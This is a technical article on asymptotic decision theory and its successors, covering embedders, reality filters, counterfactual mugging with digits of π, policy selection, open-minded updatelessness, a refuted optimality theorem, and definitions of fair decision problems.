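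In the inventor's version of the spoofer, the first driver plays against an ADT agent that knows who the first driver is. "Always straight" does well because the second driver swerves for it. If the first driver is ADT, this is the real game, ADT against ADT, so the embedder passes the filter. The agent then goes straight because it expects to do as well as "always straight".

Appel answered that the filter would still catch this embedder. Once the agent goes straight every day, the inductor learns that the agent always acts the same way as "always straight". It should then expect the embedder to give both a payoff of 1, while the real payoff is 0.

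According to the inventor, Appel's mistake was "embedding actions rather than agents". If an embedder takes only an act, two agents that do the same thing must get the same payoff. If it takes a whole agent, the second driver can respond to the agent's program. "Always straight" will go straight whatever the second driver does, so the second driver gives way. ADT chooses by working out how the other driver will respond, and a second ADT agent may try to make it give way instead. The two inputs can therefore lead to different results even if both go straight every day:

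| Once the agent goes straight every day | Spoofer that takes an act | Spoofer that takes an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of "always straight" | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff of ADT itself | 1 | 0 |
| Real payoff | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in the reality filter | 1 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the embedder's payoff for ADT provably equals the true utility, since both come from ADT playing against ADT. The inductor learns this from the proof, so the gap between them stays at zero however often the agents crash. The payoff of 1 for "always straight" also goes untested, because ADT is always the agent driving, even when it copies what "always straight" does.

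The argument requires the second driver in the embedder, when it faces ADT, to be exactly the same program as the real second driver. Appel's distinction between an agent with one embedder and an agent with three still matters, because an embedder that confuses them won't reproduce the real game. But if the designer gets this right, nothing that happens to the agent can exclude the embedder. The same was true of G in ASP, but there the agent lost only about $1,000 a day with the original sums of money, while in chicken it loses everything.

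### Whether to allow discontinuous embedders

Appel then asked whether the continuity condition of the 2016 paper would exclude such an embedder. In symbols, the condition requires that for every margin ε there be a distance d such that

if E_t[|A_t − B_t|] < d, then E_t[|F_t(A) − F_t(B)|] < ε

Here |A_t − B_t| measures the distance between the probabilities that agents A and B assign to each act. Let A be ADT and B be "always straight". As ADT converges to going straight every day, the distance goes to zero, but the inventor's embedder still gives one of them 0 and the other 1, so the embedder violates the condition for any ε below 1.

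The inventor agreed that the condition excludes this embedder, and concluded that the answer might depend on whether ADT considers discontinuous embedders. The original proof that ADT performs well used the same condition, so it doesn't cover chicken with a discontinuous embedder. The question doesn't arise in Appel's version, because an embedder there takes only an act as input and can't distinguish two agents that behave alike. The objection therefore succeeds against a version of ADT that takes whole agents as inputs and has no continuity condition, but not against Appel's version, or against the original if the designer keeps to that condition.

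Keeping the condition also partly answers Demski's worry that any repair would ruin ASP, because the correct embedder can stay on the list when the money is proportional to the prediction, though not when the predictor has a cutoff.

The condition can keep a true model of the problem off the list, but this need not hurt ADT. Suppose the other driver swerves only for programs of fewer than a hundred lines that always go straight, and otherwise goes straight. ADT's program is longer than that. The true embedder, which takes whole agents, assigns a value of 1 to "always straight", and an ADT agent that relied on it would go straight and crash. A continuous embedder in which the other driver always goes straight is wrong about short programs, but it assigns a value of 0.8 to swerving, the most ADT can get. Knowing how the other driver treats short programs would help an agent that could rewrite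 itself as one, but ADT can only copy a short program's actions.

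## Two alternatives of 2017: averaging and choosing a policy early

ADT does well in ASP because it compares whole strategies. But it compares them using the inductor's latest prices, and in some problems an agent does better if it ignores part of what it has already calculated. Abram Demski proposed two ways of handling such problems in 2017. The first scores each strategy by its average result over a long series of problems, and the second chooses a policy using the inductor's prices from a much earlier day.

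### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor called Omega picks a digit of π that the agent can't guess in advance. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Researchers call the digit a logical coin because it replaces the coin toss in the original problem.

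Suppose the agent has calculated that the digit is even, and Omega asks for the $100. Paying gains it nothing, because the digit can't turn out to be odd. But before the agent calculated the digit, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) justifies paying when the coin is an ordinary one. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* recounts that Wei Dai put the theory together partly from ideas discussed on the site. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines an updateless agent as one that picks the best mapping from observations to acts, without first updating its beliefs on what it observes. The agent judges every policy by its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Heads and tails are equally likely in the prior, so paying is the better policy.

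Garrabrant's second obstacle is that a logical inductor gives an agent no way to do the same with a calculation. In his example, the agent knows a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a predictor that is otherwise much more powerful doesn't. The agent takes a $5 bill or a $10 bill. When b is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 had b been 0.

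Suppose the reward is $1,000. The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, which is worth 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $1,010 = $507.50. But an agent that chooses after learning b takes the $10 either way and gets only $10. If b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, and if b is 1, the agent can't change what it would have done if b had been 0. Exploration doesn't cause this failure, as it did in ASP, because the predictor here can foresee when the agent will explore.

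Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. A woman with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even though refusing hurts her socially, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does have a secret. Poker players have the same reason to play weak and strong hands alike. Such situations also raise a theoretical worry, because an agent that hasn't yet learned b would like to commit to taking the $5 if b is 0, and so has a reason to replace its own decision theory.

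Unlike a Bayesian agent, an inductor has no prior to return to. Its first prices are nearly arbitrary, and its later prices are not simply the first prices updated on new facts, because they depend on which traders have made money. Researchers tried to replace the missing prior with universal inductors, which are roughly inductors that never see any theorems, but Garrabrant reports that this does not work.

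*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* compares the difficulty to that of a limited agent directing a more powerful one. An early agent facing a coin flip can write down "pay if it lands tails" for its later self to follow. But when the uncertainty is about mathematics, the later self knows far more than the early agent could list in advance, so the early agent has to hand control to a program it doesn't fully understand.

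### Why ADT doesn't pay

ADT refuses to pay for the digit of π. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) explains that it always uses the inductor's best estimate of the payoff it would get right now. Once the inductor knows that the digit is even, the estimates are

E_t[F_t("always pay")] = −$100 and E_t[F_t("always refuse")] = $0

so the agent copies "always refuse". If the embedder takes whole strategies as input, "always pay" scores $10,000 on days when the digit is odd. Copying it on those days doesn't help, because Omega's prediction is about what the agent would do if asked, and it would refuse.

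In 2018, one of ADT's inventors suggested using a small amount of computation to choose which strategy to copy, and then a large amount to run it. If the agent has to choose before it can calculate the digit, it estimates the value of "always pay" at $4,950 and chooses that strategy. The inventor found this somewhat unsatisfying because nothing in the theory determines how small the first amount should be.

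### Averaging over a series of problems

Averaging decision theory, which Demski sets out in the same post, evaluates a strategy on a series of similar problems. Knowing the answer to the current problem therefore makes little difference, so the agent doesn't have to choose a policy early.

The theory assumes a trustworthy formal system that can prove what the agent would have earned if it had followed another strategy. Nobody has built such a system. Demski takes it for granted in order to find out whether solving Garrabrant's first obstacle, the estimates for untaken acts, would also solve the second. Let U_i(B) be the payoff in problem i if the agent had followed strategy B throughout. The strategy's score after n problems is its average:

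Ū_n(B) = (1/n) · Σ_{i=1}^{n} U_i(B)

The agent has a finite list of strategies and a small margin ε. In problem n it proceeds as follows.

1. It works out which strategy it used in problem n − 1.
2. It calculates Ū_{n−1}(B) for every strategy B on the list.
3. If another strategy's average is more than ε above that of its current strategy, it switches. Otherwise it keeps the current one.

The margin stops the agent from switching forever between two nearly equal strategies. The score leaves out problem n because its payoff usually depends on the choice the agent is still making.

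Suppose Omega uses 1,000 successive digits of π, and half of them are even. Always paying would have earned 500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4,950,000, an average of $4,950 per digit, while always refusing would have earned nothing. The agent therefore pays whenever Omega asks, even if it knows that today's digit is even.

The theory's guarantee rests on two assumptions. The average of every strategy on the list must converge. The series must also be "tail-dependent", which means that if two strategies make the same choices from some point on, their averages have the same limit. Early mistakes may affect later payoffs as long as their effects eventually disappear from the average. Given both assumptions, the agent A satisfies

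lim Ū_n(A) ≥ lim Ū_n(B) − ε for every strategy B on the list

This is because every average eventually stays within ε/2 of its limit. From then on, the agent switches only if another average is more than ε higher, so the new strategy must also have a higher limit. Since the list is finite, the agent can switch only finitely many times. After the last switch, it behaves exactly like one strategy, and by tail-dependence it gets that strategy's average. No other strategy can have a limit more than ε higher, or the agent would have switched again. If the averages take too long to calculate, the agent can use an inductor's estimates of them, which have the same limits.

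Demski considers the theory very similar to ADT. Both have a finite list of strategies, promise good results only in the limit, and need to be given a method for working out what another strategy would earn. The main difference is that ADT chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff in the present round, while averaging chooses the one with the highest average over all rounds so far. In the discussion, Demski adds that ADT, unlike tail-dependence, can handle only problems where the best strategy makes the same move every time. That is true of the guarantee in the 2016 paper, but Appel's later version doesn't have this restriction. Demski doubted that an agent could use ADT's optimistic method to learn what other strategies would earn, because the method seemed to go wrong even in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of ADT.

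A more basic weakness is that the result depends on how the designer builds the series. If the series contains only problems in which the digit is even, paying averages −$100 and the agent refuses. But an agent facing Omega with an even digit is in the same situation whichever series the designer chose. Demski compares choosing a series to choosing a prior in UDT, and suggests taking the broader series unless there is a reason not to. This advice is sensible for digits of π, but few real decisions come with an obvious series.

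### Choosing a policy with early prices

The other proposal, policy selection, appeared in December 2017. Soares and Fallenstein had already used the name for an idea in decision theory that they described as promising. In Demski's version, the agent runs its inductor only up to an early day f(n), uses the resulting prices to choose a policy, and then applies that policy using everything it knows on day n. The function f must grow without limit but much more slowly than n. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent on day 1,048,576 chooses its policy with the prices of day 20.

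A policy here is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an act. It can be as simple as "always take act 1", or it can compare the conditional estimates of day n and take the best act, as the 2016 agent does. With m = f(n), the agent chooses the policy p with the highest

E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

The formula refers to an unspecified day x because n may be too large for the early market to price statements about it sensibly. On rare days, the agent picks a policy at random, using a rule that the market of day f(n) can't predict. The list of policies grows slowly because, if it grew too fast, the policy that looked best would often be one whose value the market had badly overestimated.

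In ASP, suppose the predictor uses the prices of day g(n), where f(n) < g(n) < n. For example, if n is 1,048,576, f(n) could be 20 and g(n) 1,024.

1. On day 20, the market doesn't know the prediction, but it expects the predictor to be able to repeat the calculation that selects the policy. It therefore values "always take act 1" at about $1,000,000 and "always take act 2" at about $1,000. The agent selects "always take act 1".
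2. With the prices of day 1,024, the predictor works out which policy the agent selected and puts in the money.
3. On day 1,048,576, the agent can calculate the prediction for itself. Act 2 would now pay $1,000 more, but the policy ignores this and takes act 1.

Exploration does no harm here because the predictor can also work out when the agent will pick a random policy, so the agent sees what happens when it predictably takes act 2. Policy selection can also deal with the predictor that has a cutoff of 95%. A policy of taking act 1 with a probability of 96% would earn $1,000,000 plus an average of $40.

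Demski applies policy selection to several other problems:

- In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns to take the $10, since it tries every policy occasionally.
- In counterfactual mugging, it learns to pay if the digit is too hard for the market of day f(n) to calculate.
- In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Paying doesn't change the chance of disaster, so the agent learns to refuse.
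- In another problem, a creator runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers, which is a nuisance but better than not existing. The agent plants them if, on day f(n), it can't yet tell whether it exists. If its axioms already imply that it exists, the method may fail.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, Demski thinks it plausible that each agent will cooperate with a probability slightly higher than its estimate that the other will. Two such agents would push each other towards full cooperation, although each could gain by cooperating slightly less.

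Policy selection apparently fails in Troll Bridge, where the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Suppose the market of day f(n) has a proof that crossing yields nothing. The selected policy is then not to cross, so the agent crosses only when exploring, and crossing does yield nothing. The claim is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable, as in the five-and-ten problem. A slower f only delays the failure, since the market eventually finds the proof as long as f keeps growing. Demski had not checked the argument in detail. In the comments, Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the wealth favored crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its money once the proof appeared.

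Demski presents policy selection as a way to recover what researchers had hoped to get from ADT. The early market in effect replaces the embedder. It cannot yet calculate the prediction, so it can treat the prediction as depending on the policy. The designer no longer has to write an embedder in which the prediction responds to the strategy, but must choose f. If f(n) came after g(n) in ASP, the early market could already calculate the prediction, and the agent would take act 2.

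### How early is early enough

Choosing f is difficult because prices on a very early day are chaotic, while those on a later day may already reflect the fact that the agent should ignore. Suppose that prices become reasonable only on day 1,000. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent must wait until day 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, before it chooses policies sensibly. If f(n) is the square root of n, it waits until day 1,000,000. But with the square root, the market has much more time to calculate digits of π by day f(n), and the agent refuses to pay for any digit it already knows. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on choosing f.

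Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise one. Richard Ngo later suggested using an even earlier market to decide how to use the market of day f(n). Demski preferred to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. Martín Soto added that extra stages give some protection but leave the earliest stage just as likely to choose badly. Soto considers the problem unsolvable in general, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already studied that information or was lucky with its prior. Soto therefore agreed with Demski that researchers have to think about the priors humans actually have.

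Since 2023, much of this discussion has concerned open-minded updatelessness, which lets an updateless agent revise its prior in some circumstances. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider an agent that has committed to a policy and then becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. The agent works out what prior it should have had and follows the policy that is best under that prior. This would help with gaps in an early market's beliefs, but it doesn't determine when a calculated digit should count.

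*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an agent that follows UDT can easily fail to learn, in a way that seems bad. In one example, Omega asks for $100 every week because of the same digit of π, and UDT recommends paying forever. In another, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance of being born in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings on Earth. The agent then refuses muggings even after seeing that it is on Earth.

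The post describes a condition called Eventual Learning that would prevent this, although Demski does not necessarily endorse it as a requirement of rationality. On day t, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it had after the first h(t) days of observations, where h grows without limit. This is very close to policy selection, with h in place of f. If h(t) is the square root of t and the agent learned the digit on day 10, it stops paying around day 100. If Omega uses a new digit each time, an agent whose h lags far enough behind can keep paying. A commenter on the post objects that for any one fact, the agent must still choose between learning from it and gaining by ignoring it. Demski replies that in repeated problems an agent can do some of each. Both are right, but the reply does not settle how fast h should grow, which was also an open question for f.

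*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) replaces the delay with a bargain. The designer divides the prior into hypotheses and starts from a fallback policy π_0, the one that an agent would follow if it updated on everything. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains under each hypothesis i:

Π_i (E_i[U | π] − E_i[U | π_0])

No hypothesis's gain can be negative, so the agent can't sacrifice one hypothesis to benefit another. In counterfactual mugging, suppose "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are separate hypotheses. The fallback policy refuses to pay and gets $0 under both. Paying gets $10,000 under one but −$100 under the other, so the bargain rules it out. If a single hypothesis covers both possibilities, the method reduces to ordinary UDT and the agent pays. The division into hypotheses therefore matters here as much as f does in policy selection. Demski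 also points out that if two hypotheses value exactly opposite things, no policy can benefit both, and the product is zero even when the other hypotheses could gain.

In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski still counts the need for a prior as a real drawback of UDT, and asks which mathematical truths the prior should contain. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, defines the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence, but doesn't specify which changes to allow. In a December 2025 comment, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning, proposes a clear rule, that an agent should rely on its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience. It could then pay after a coin toss and still come to accept facts about the digits of π. Kosoy believes that her own standard for such agents implies something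 like Eventual Learning, but she had not proved it when she wrote the comment.

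## The error in the first optimality theorem, and what counts as a fair problem

Appel also reported in the 2018 restatement that a central theorem of the original paper was false. The theorem is about SADT, the half of the theory that works with a single embedder. It states that in any embedder meeting the paper's conditions, the argmax agent dominates every strategy on its list, so its long-run average payoff is at least as high as any of theirs.

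ADT copies some argmax agent every day, so there is little reason to expect it to do well unless argmax agents do. The theorem needs a proof, though it may look obvious. An agent that picked the best strategy and kept to it would do as well as that strategy. But when several strategies look equally good, an agent that copies the best strategy each day may mix them or switch between them, and the result can be worse than any one of them.

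### The faulty step

The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Group together the strategies whose expected payoffs are the same in the limit, and take the best group. In the long run, the estimate for every strategy in this group is higher than the estimate for any other strategy by more than some small margin η.
2. The paper's smoothed argmax gives no weight to strategies that far behind. The agent therefore ends up mixing only strategies from the best group.
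3. Because these strategies are equally good, the agent's probabilities for each act converge to those of any strategy A in the group.
4. By the continuity condition, the agent's payoff then converges to A's payoff, which is the highest available.

Appel found that step 3 doesn't follow, because two strategies can have the same expected payoff and still behave differently. If "always left" and "always right" both have an expected payoff of 1, the agent mixes them equally and goes left half the time, which is not close to what either strategy does.

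A simple game shows that this matters. The agent and an opponent each go left or right, and the agent gets 1 if they make the same move and 0 otherwise. The opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent but makes its own random draw. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected payoff is

p² + (1 − p)²

"Always left" and "always right" each earn 1 a day. The smoothed argmax mixes them equally, so p is 0.5 and the agent earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. After 1,000 days it is about 500 behind either strategy, and its average loss never shrinks. Making the smoothing parameter smaller doesn't help, because the two estimates are equal and the agent mixes them equally however small the parameter is.

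The game meets the paper's conditions. Both strategies converge, the payoff converges for any agent that converges, and changing p by 0.01 changes the payoff by at most 0.02. The game therefore refutes the theorem itself as well as the proof.

One of the theory's inventors at first thought the proof might be valid. When Appel quoted the sentence containing step 3, the inventor agreed that it was an error but thought something like the theorem might still be provable. Appel had said, in effect, that the theorem was wrong and couldn't be fixed. Both could be right if the new theorem covers fewer embedders or uses a different argmax.

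The paper could narrow the class by requiring that a mixture of strategies earn the average of what those strategies earn separately. ASP meets this requirement when the money is proportional to the prediction. An agent that takes act 1 half the time then gets $500,500, halfway between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The matching game fails the requirement because the opponent changes its behavior along with the agent. The proof would no longer need step 3 if the class were narrowed this way.

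### The evil problem

In Appel's own version of the theory, the agent takes one definite act each day and the embedder gives the opponent the same act, so they always match and the matching game is not a counterexample. But Appel found another problem in which this version of the argmax agent does far worse than the strategies it copies.

The problem is adapted from one by the LessWrong user drnickbone, who published several puzzles of this type in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). Omega offers two boxes, one blank and one shiny, and the agent may take one. The shiny box is worth $10 in itself. Omega predicts which box the argmax agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. Its predictions are always right.

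| Omega's prediction about the argmax agent | Value of the blank box | Value of the shiny box |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the blank box | $0 | $1,010 |
| It takes the shiny box | $1,000 | $10 |

The embedder F puts a strategy's act in place of the agent's choice and leaves Omega's prediction alone, since that prediction is about the argmax agent whoever is choosing. Let q be the market's price for "the argmax agent takes the shiny box". The two estimates are then

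E_t[F_t(blank)] = 1,000q

E_t[F_t(shiny)] = 1,000(1 − q) + 10

They are equal when q = 0.505. If q is lower, the shiny box looks better, so the agent takes it and traders raise the price. If q is higher, the agent takes the blank box and the price falls. The price therefore settles near 0.505, and the agent takes the shiny box on about 50.5% of days. "Always blank" and "always shiny" each earn an average of $505. The argmax agent never gets the $1,000, so it earns only the $10 for the shiny box on 50.5% of days, an average of $5.05. (Appel's post prints 50.25%, $502.50 and $5.025, which do not follow from the payoffs it states.)

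More experience doesn't help the agent. After each choice it can work out that the money was in the other box. Its estimates for the two strategies are correct, and so is its estimate of $5.05 for itself. It loses because the box it doesn't take is always the better one.

Appel had already described a similar failure in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), which asks when an agent that maximises expected utility would choose successors that do the same. In his example, a CDT agent plays matching pennies against a powerful predictor and always loses. It can calculate that the other side of the coin would have won, so it learns to switch unpredictably between heads and tails. It ends up expecting 0.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails, but 0 from "whatever I pick". An EDT agent expects 0 from all three, because it takes its own choice as evidence about the prediction.

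### Whether Omega can predict the 2016 agent

The same inventor denied that anyone could build the evil problem against the original theory. The 2016 theorem is about the limit as a small parameter goes to zero. That limit may not be computable, so Omega might be unable to predict what the limiting agent would do.

Appel agreed that the evil problem fails against the original version, but pointed to a different feature, that agents in that version output probabilities and can randomise perfectly. This would help with the payoffs above. Suppose the agent takes the shiny box with probability 0.505, and Omega knows this probability but not the result of the draw. Omega's best imitation of the agent is a separate draw with the same probability. The two draws differ 49.995% of the time, so the agent gets an average of $499.95 from the money and $5.05 from the shiny box, for a total of $505, as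 much as either constant strategy earns.

The inventor replied that the limit would block the problem even if agents could not randomise. This seems right for the limiting agent, but it gives little protection to an agent that somebody runs. The designer has to choose a value for the parameter, and an embedder can then contain the resulting program, as in the inventor's restatement of chicken. If the agent also lacks a private source of randomness, Omega can predict it.

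The matching game is still a counterexample to the 2016 theorem. Its opponent copies the probabilities of whatever agent is playing, so the embedder doesn't need to contain the argmax agent.

### Payoffs that depend only on acts

No decision theory can do best in every possible problem, because someone could punish the agents who follow it. In drnickbone's version of Newcomb's problem, Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent follows timeless decision theory (TDT). Under TDT, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for every program that makes the same decision in the same way. Losing to this Omega doesn't count against TDT. Researchers therefore wanted to define a "fair" problem, so that they could ask whether a theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

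In the 2016 paper, a problem is fair if any two agents that do the same thing get the same payoff, however they reached their decisions. This excludes the Omega that checks for followers of TDT, and the embedder for chicken in which the other driver swerves for "always straight" but not for an ADT agent that goes straight every day. It admits Newcomb's problem, provided the prediction depends only on what the agent will do.

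This definition is attractive because an agent that can copy any strategy's acts seems to have no excuse for earning less. But the agent has to know which acts to copy. *Probabilistic Tiling* describes a problem that rewards an agent for performing a "hamster dance" whose steps it only half remembers. Another program knows the steps, so the agent may do better by turning itself into that program than by guessing the next move, even though the reward depends only on the moves. ADT avoids this difficulty by requiring every strategy on its list to be computable.

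But the evil problem is also fair in this sense, because anyone who takes the blank box on a given day gets exactly what the argmax agent would have got by taking it. In Appel's version, an embedder's only input is an act, so every embedder meets the definition.

The same construction works against any theory. Omega works out what the theory recommends in this problem and pays more for doing something else. Researchers later turned this into a theorem of provability logic, which studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. They also proved that for every problem in a precisely defined class where only acts matter, some finite set of true axioms would let a version of UDT do as well as any agent could. But adding axioms makes the agent a different program, and someone can then design a new evil problem for that program.

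drnickbone's own puzzles show how difficult it is to say what is unfair here. In one of them, Omega has simulated a follower of TDT facing the same two boxes, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. A real follower of TDT reasons that its choice will match the simulation's, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A follower of CDT takes both and gets $1,001,000. In another, Omega puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a follower of TDT is least likely to take, and uses the lowest number to break ties. A follower of TDT can do no better than to pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1.

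Some readers objected that the agents in the first puzzle don't face the same problem, because a follower of CDT knows that it is not the simulated agent, while a follower of TDT can't rule out that it is. One commenter answered with a variant that treats the two theories alike. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT or of TDT, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The follower of TDT still takes one box and averages $500,000, while the follower of CDT takes both and averages $501,000. But the follower of TDT would do worse by also taking both boxes, because each agent would then get only $1,000.

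The commenter concluded that in all these problems, the best a particular agent can do is not the best that anyone can do. This description is more useful than "unfair", and it fits the evil problem well. Because Omega always predicts the argmax agent correctly, that agent can never get more than $10 a day. If it got $10 every day by always taking the shiny box, Omega would put $1,000 in the blank box every day, and "always blank" would earn $1,000 a day. The agent's average shortfall would rise from about $500 to $990, even though its income had almost doubled. Regret is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent has chosen in this problem.

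A commenter on *Probabilistic Tiling* thought that writing the payoff as a function of acts guaranteed fairness. Appel replied that the environment could still contain a hard-wired predictor of the argmax agent. Learning that the argmax agent had chosen an act could then make that act look much worse. In the evil problem, the blank box has an expected value of $505, but $0 given that the argmax agent takes it. The commenter then restated the missing condition as a requirement that the payoff for an act be uncorrelated with certain facts about which acts particular agents choose.

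### Regret-free embedders

Appel's alternative definition tests whether the argmax agent would have gained by optimising for the wrong problem. An embedder F is "regret-free" if, for every embedder G,

liminf_{t→∞} (E_t[F_t(am_F)] − E_t[F_t(am_G)]) ≥ 0

The first term is the payoff the agent expects in F if it optimises for F, and the second is the payoff it expects in F if it optimises for G. In a regret-free embedder, the agent never expects, in the long run, to do better in F by mistaking it for G.

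This condition also covers every strategy on the list. For any strategy a, there is an embedder G that assigns 1 to doing what a does that day and 0 to anything else. The argmax agent for G does what a does, so if F is regret-free, the argmax agent for F must expect to do at least as well as a. The 2016 theorem was supposed to prove nearly the same thing, but about the agent's actual average payoffs rather than its expectations. The definition thus assumes much of the result that researchers wanted to derive from it.

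The evil problem, F, fails the test because an agent optimising for a different problem earns more in it. Suppose G pays only for taking the blank box. The argmax agent for G takes the blank box every day and earns an expected $505 a day in F, while the argmax agent for F earns an expected $5.05.

The problem becomes regret-free with a small change to the embedder, which now puts the input act in both places so that Omega predicts whoever is choosing. The blank box is then always worth $0 and the shiny box $10. The argmax agent takes the shiny box, and would do no better with any other embedder. Appel regards this as a faithful model of the evil problem, and one that treats everyone alike, since followers of CDT and EDT now get $0 or $10 too. A comment on *Probabilistic Tiling* suggests that an ordinary reinforcement learner would arrive at much the same model in matching pennies, because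 it would learn to believe that its act causes the predictor's response.

Appel conjectured that ADT would do as well as the argmax agent if every embedder on its list were regret-free. But the later proof in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* uses stricter filters instead.

The definition is flawed because it considers only the argmax agent's regret. Suppose Omega predicts which box a follower of some other theory will take and puts the money in the other box. The argmax agent can learn the prediction and take the money, so it has no regret and the problem counts as fair. The other theory's follower always finds its box empty. Winning in all regret-free problems would therefore not show that the argmax agent is better than its rivals, because some of those problems are rigged against them.

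The matching game shows the opposite fault. With the smoothed argmax of 2016, the agent earns 0.5, but it would earn 1 if it optimised for an embedder that rewarded only going left. The game is therefore unfair by this test, although nobody in it is trying to punish the agent. With the ordinary argmax of 2018, the agent earns 1 and the game is regret-free.

Appel considered defining fairness separately for each agent, so that a problem would be fair to an agent if that agent had no regrets in it. But then reasonable problems could count as unfair to simple agents. An agent that always takes the $5 in the five-and-ten problem would earn more if it took the $10, so the problem would count as unfair to that agent even though the agent simply chose badly.

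## The counterexample and the repaired proof of October 2018

Even if argmax agents did well, ADT would need its own result, because it isn't given the right embedder and has to choose among those that the reality filter admits. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* conjectures that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT dominates am_F on every embedder F whose score in the filter stays above some fixed positive number. An embedder is regret-free if its argmax agent never expects, in the long run, to gain by optimising for a different embedder.

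If the conjecture were true, ADT would lose nothing on average by starting out unsure which model to trust. Appel thought at one point that there was a proof, and later a disproof, but both had errors. A further attempt at a disproof had a gap that Appel couldn't close. The conjecture was still open in September 2018, though Appel suspected it was false.

### Why the betting proof fails

The attempted proof looks for a trader that would get rich if ADT kept preferring a wrong embedder. Let F be the true embedder, and suppose its argmax agent expects 0.6. A rival embedder, G, promises 0.7, so ADT uses G. Both embedders pass the reality filter, which means they give nearly the same estimate for ADT itself. The trader does three things:

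- It sells a share that pays G_t(am_G), for 0.7.
- It buys a share that pays F_t(am_G), for at most 0.6. The price can't be higher in the long run because F is regret-free.
- It buys a share that pays G_t(ADT_t) and sells one that pays F_t(ADT_t). These have nearly the same price, so together they cost almost nothing.

The trader collects at least 0.1. ADT then copies am_G, so both agents take the same act, and the shares the trader bought pay exactly what it owes on the shares it sold. The trader therefore keeps the 0.1. No trader can keep doing this forever against an inductor, so no single rival can stay clearly ahead of F.

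The proof breaks down when several rivals are about level. The trader can't tell which one ADT will use, and its shares don't cancel if it bets on the wrong one. It could try to avoid this problem with conditional contracts, which lapse on days when ADT uses a different embedder. But it would then be selling G_t(am_G) at its conditional price, which is the estimate given that ADT copies am_G. That estimate may be well below 0.7, which would eliminate the profit. Appel tried more complicated trades and ran into the same problem each time.

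### A game of chicken that pays 0.729

Appel's candidate for a counterexample uses this difference between the two prices. Two copies of the same ADT agent play chicken every day. A driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.8 for swerving, and 0 in a crash. The agent has three strategies: always swerve, always go straight, or consult a random number generator that tells it to swerve 90% of the time. The two drivers' generators are independent. The list contains two embedders from the dispute of 2017:

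- F is the copy embedder, which puts the input act in both cars.
- G is the delusion embedder, which puts the input act in the first car and has the real ADT agent drive the second.

Suppose that both drivers in F swerve with probability p. Each gets 0.8 when she swerves and 1 when she alone goes straight, so her expected payoff is

0.8p + (1 − p)p = 1.8p − p²

This reaches its maximum of 0.81 at p = 0.9. The drivers crash on 1% of days, but their gains on the days when only one of them swerves outweigh the losses from crashing. The argmax agent for F therefore learns to consult the generator. Appel notes that adding generators with other probabilities would not change the result.

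If the input is ADT itself, both embedders describe the real game, so both pass the reality filter, but ADT can't settle on either.

Suppose the market assigns a probability near 1 to ADT using the copy embedder. The other driver then swerves 90% of the time, so the delusion embedder assigns going straight a value of 0.9. This is more than 0.81, so ADT uses the delusion embedder instead.

Now suppose the market is nearly certain that ADT will use the delusion embedder. As before, the price of "the agent swerves" then settles near 0.8, where both acts are worth 0.8. The copy embedder promises 0.81, so ADT uses that one. (Appel takes 0.8 as the delusion embedder's promise at this point. Its argmax agent would really earn only 0.64 there, but this only strengthens the argument.)

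The market must therefore remain unable to predict which embedder ADT will use. This requires the two promises to be almost equal, since traders could otherwise predict that ADT would use the embedder with the higher one. The copy embedder's promise is always 0.81, so the delusion embedder's promise must approach 0.81 too.

Let q be the probability that ADT uses the delusion embedder and goes straight. The other driver swerves only when both agents use the copy embedder, and then 90% of the time. In the delusion embedder, going straight is therefore worth 0.9(1 − q), or 0.81 when q = 0.1. At that value of q, swerving is worth 0.8 and consulting the generator is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.801, so going straight is still the best strategy. If q fell to 0.05, going straight would be worth 0.855, and ADT would use the delusion embedder more often.

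The two drivers run the same program with the same prices, so they always use the same embedder.

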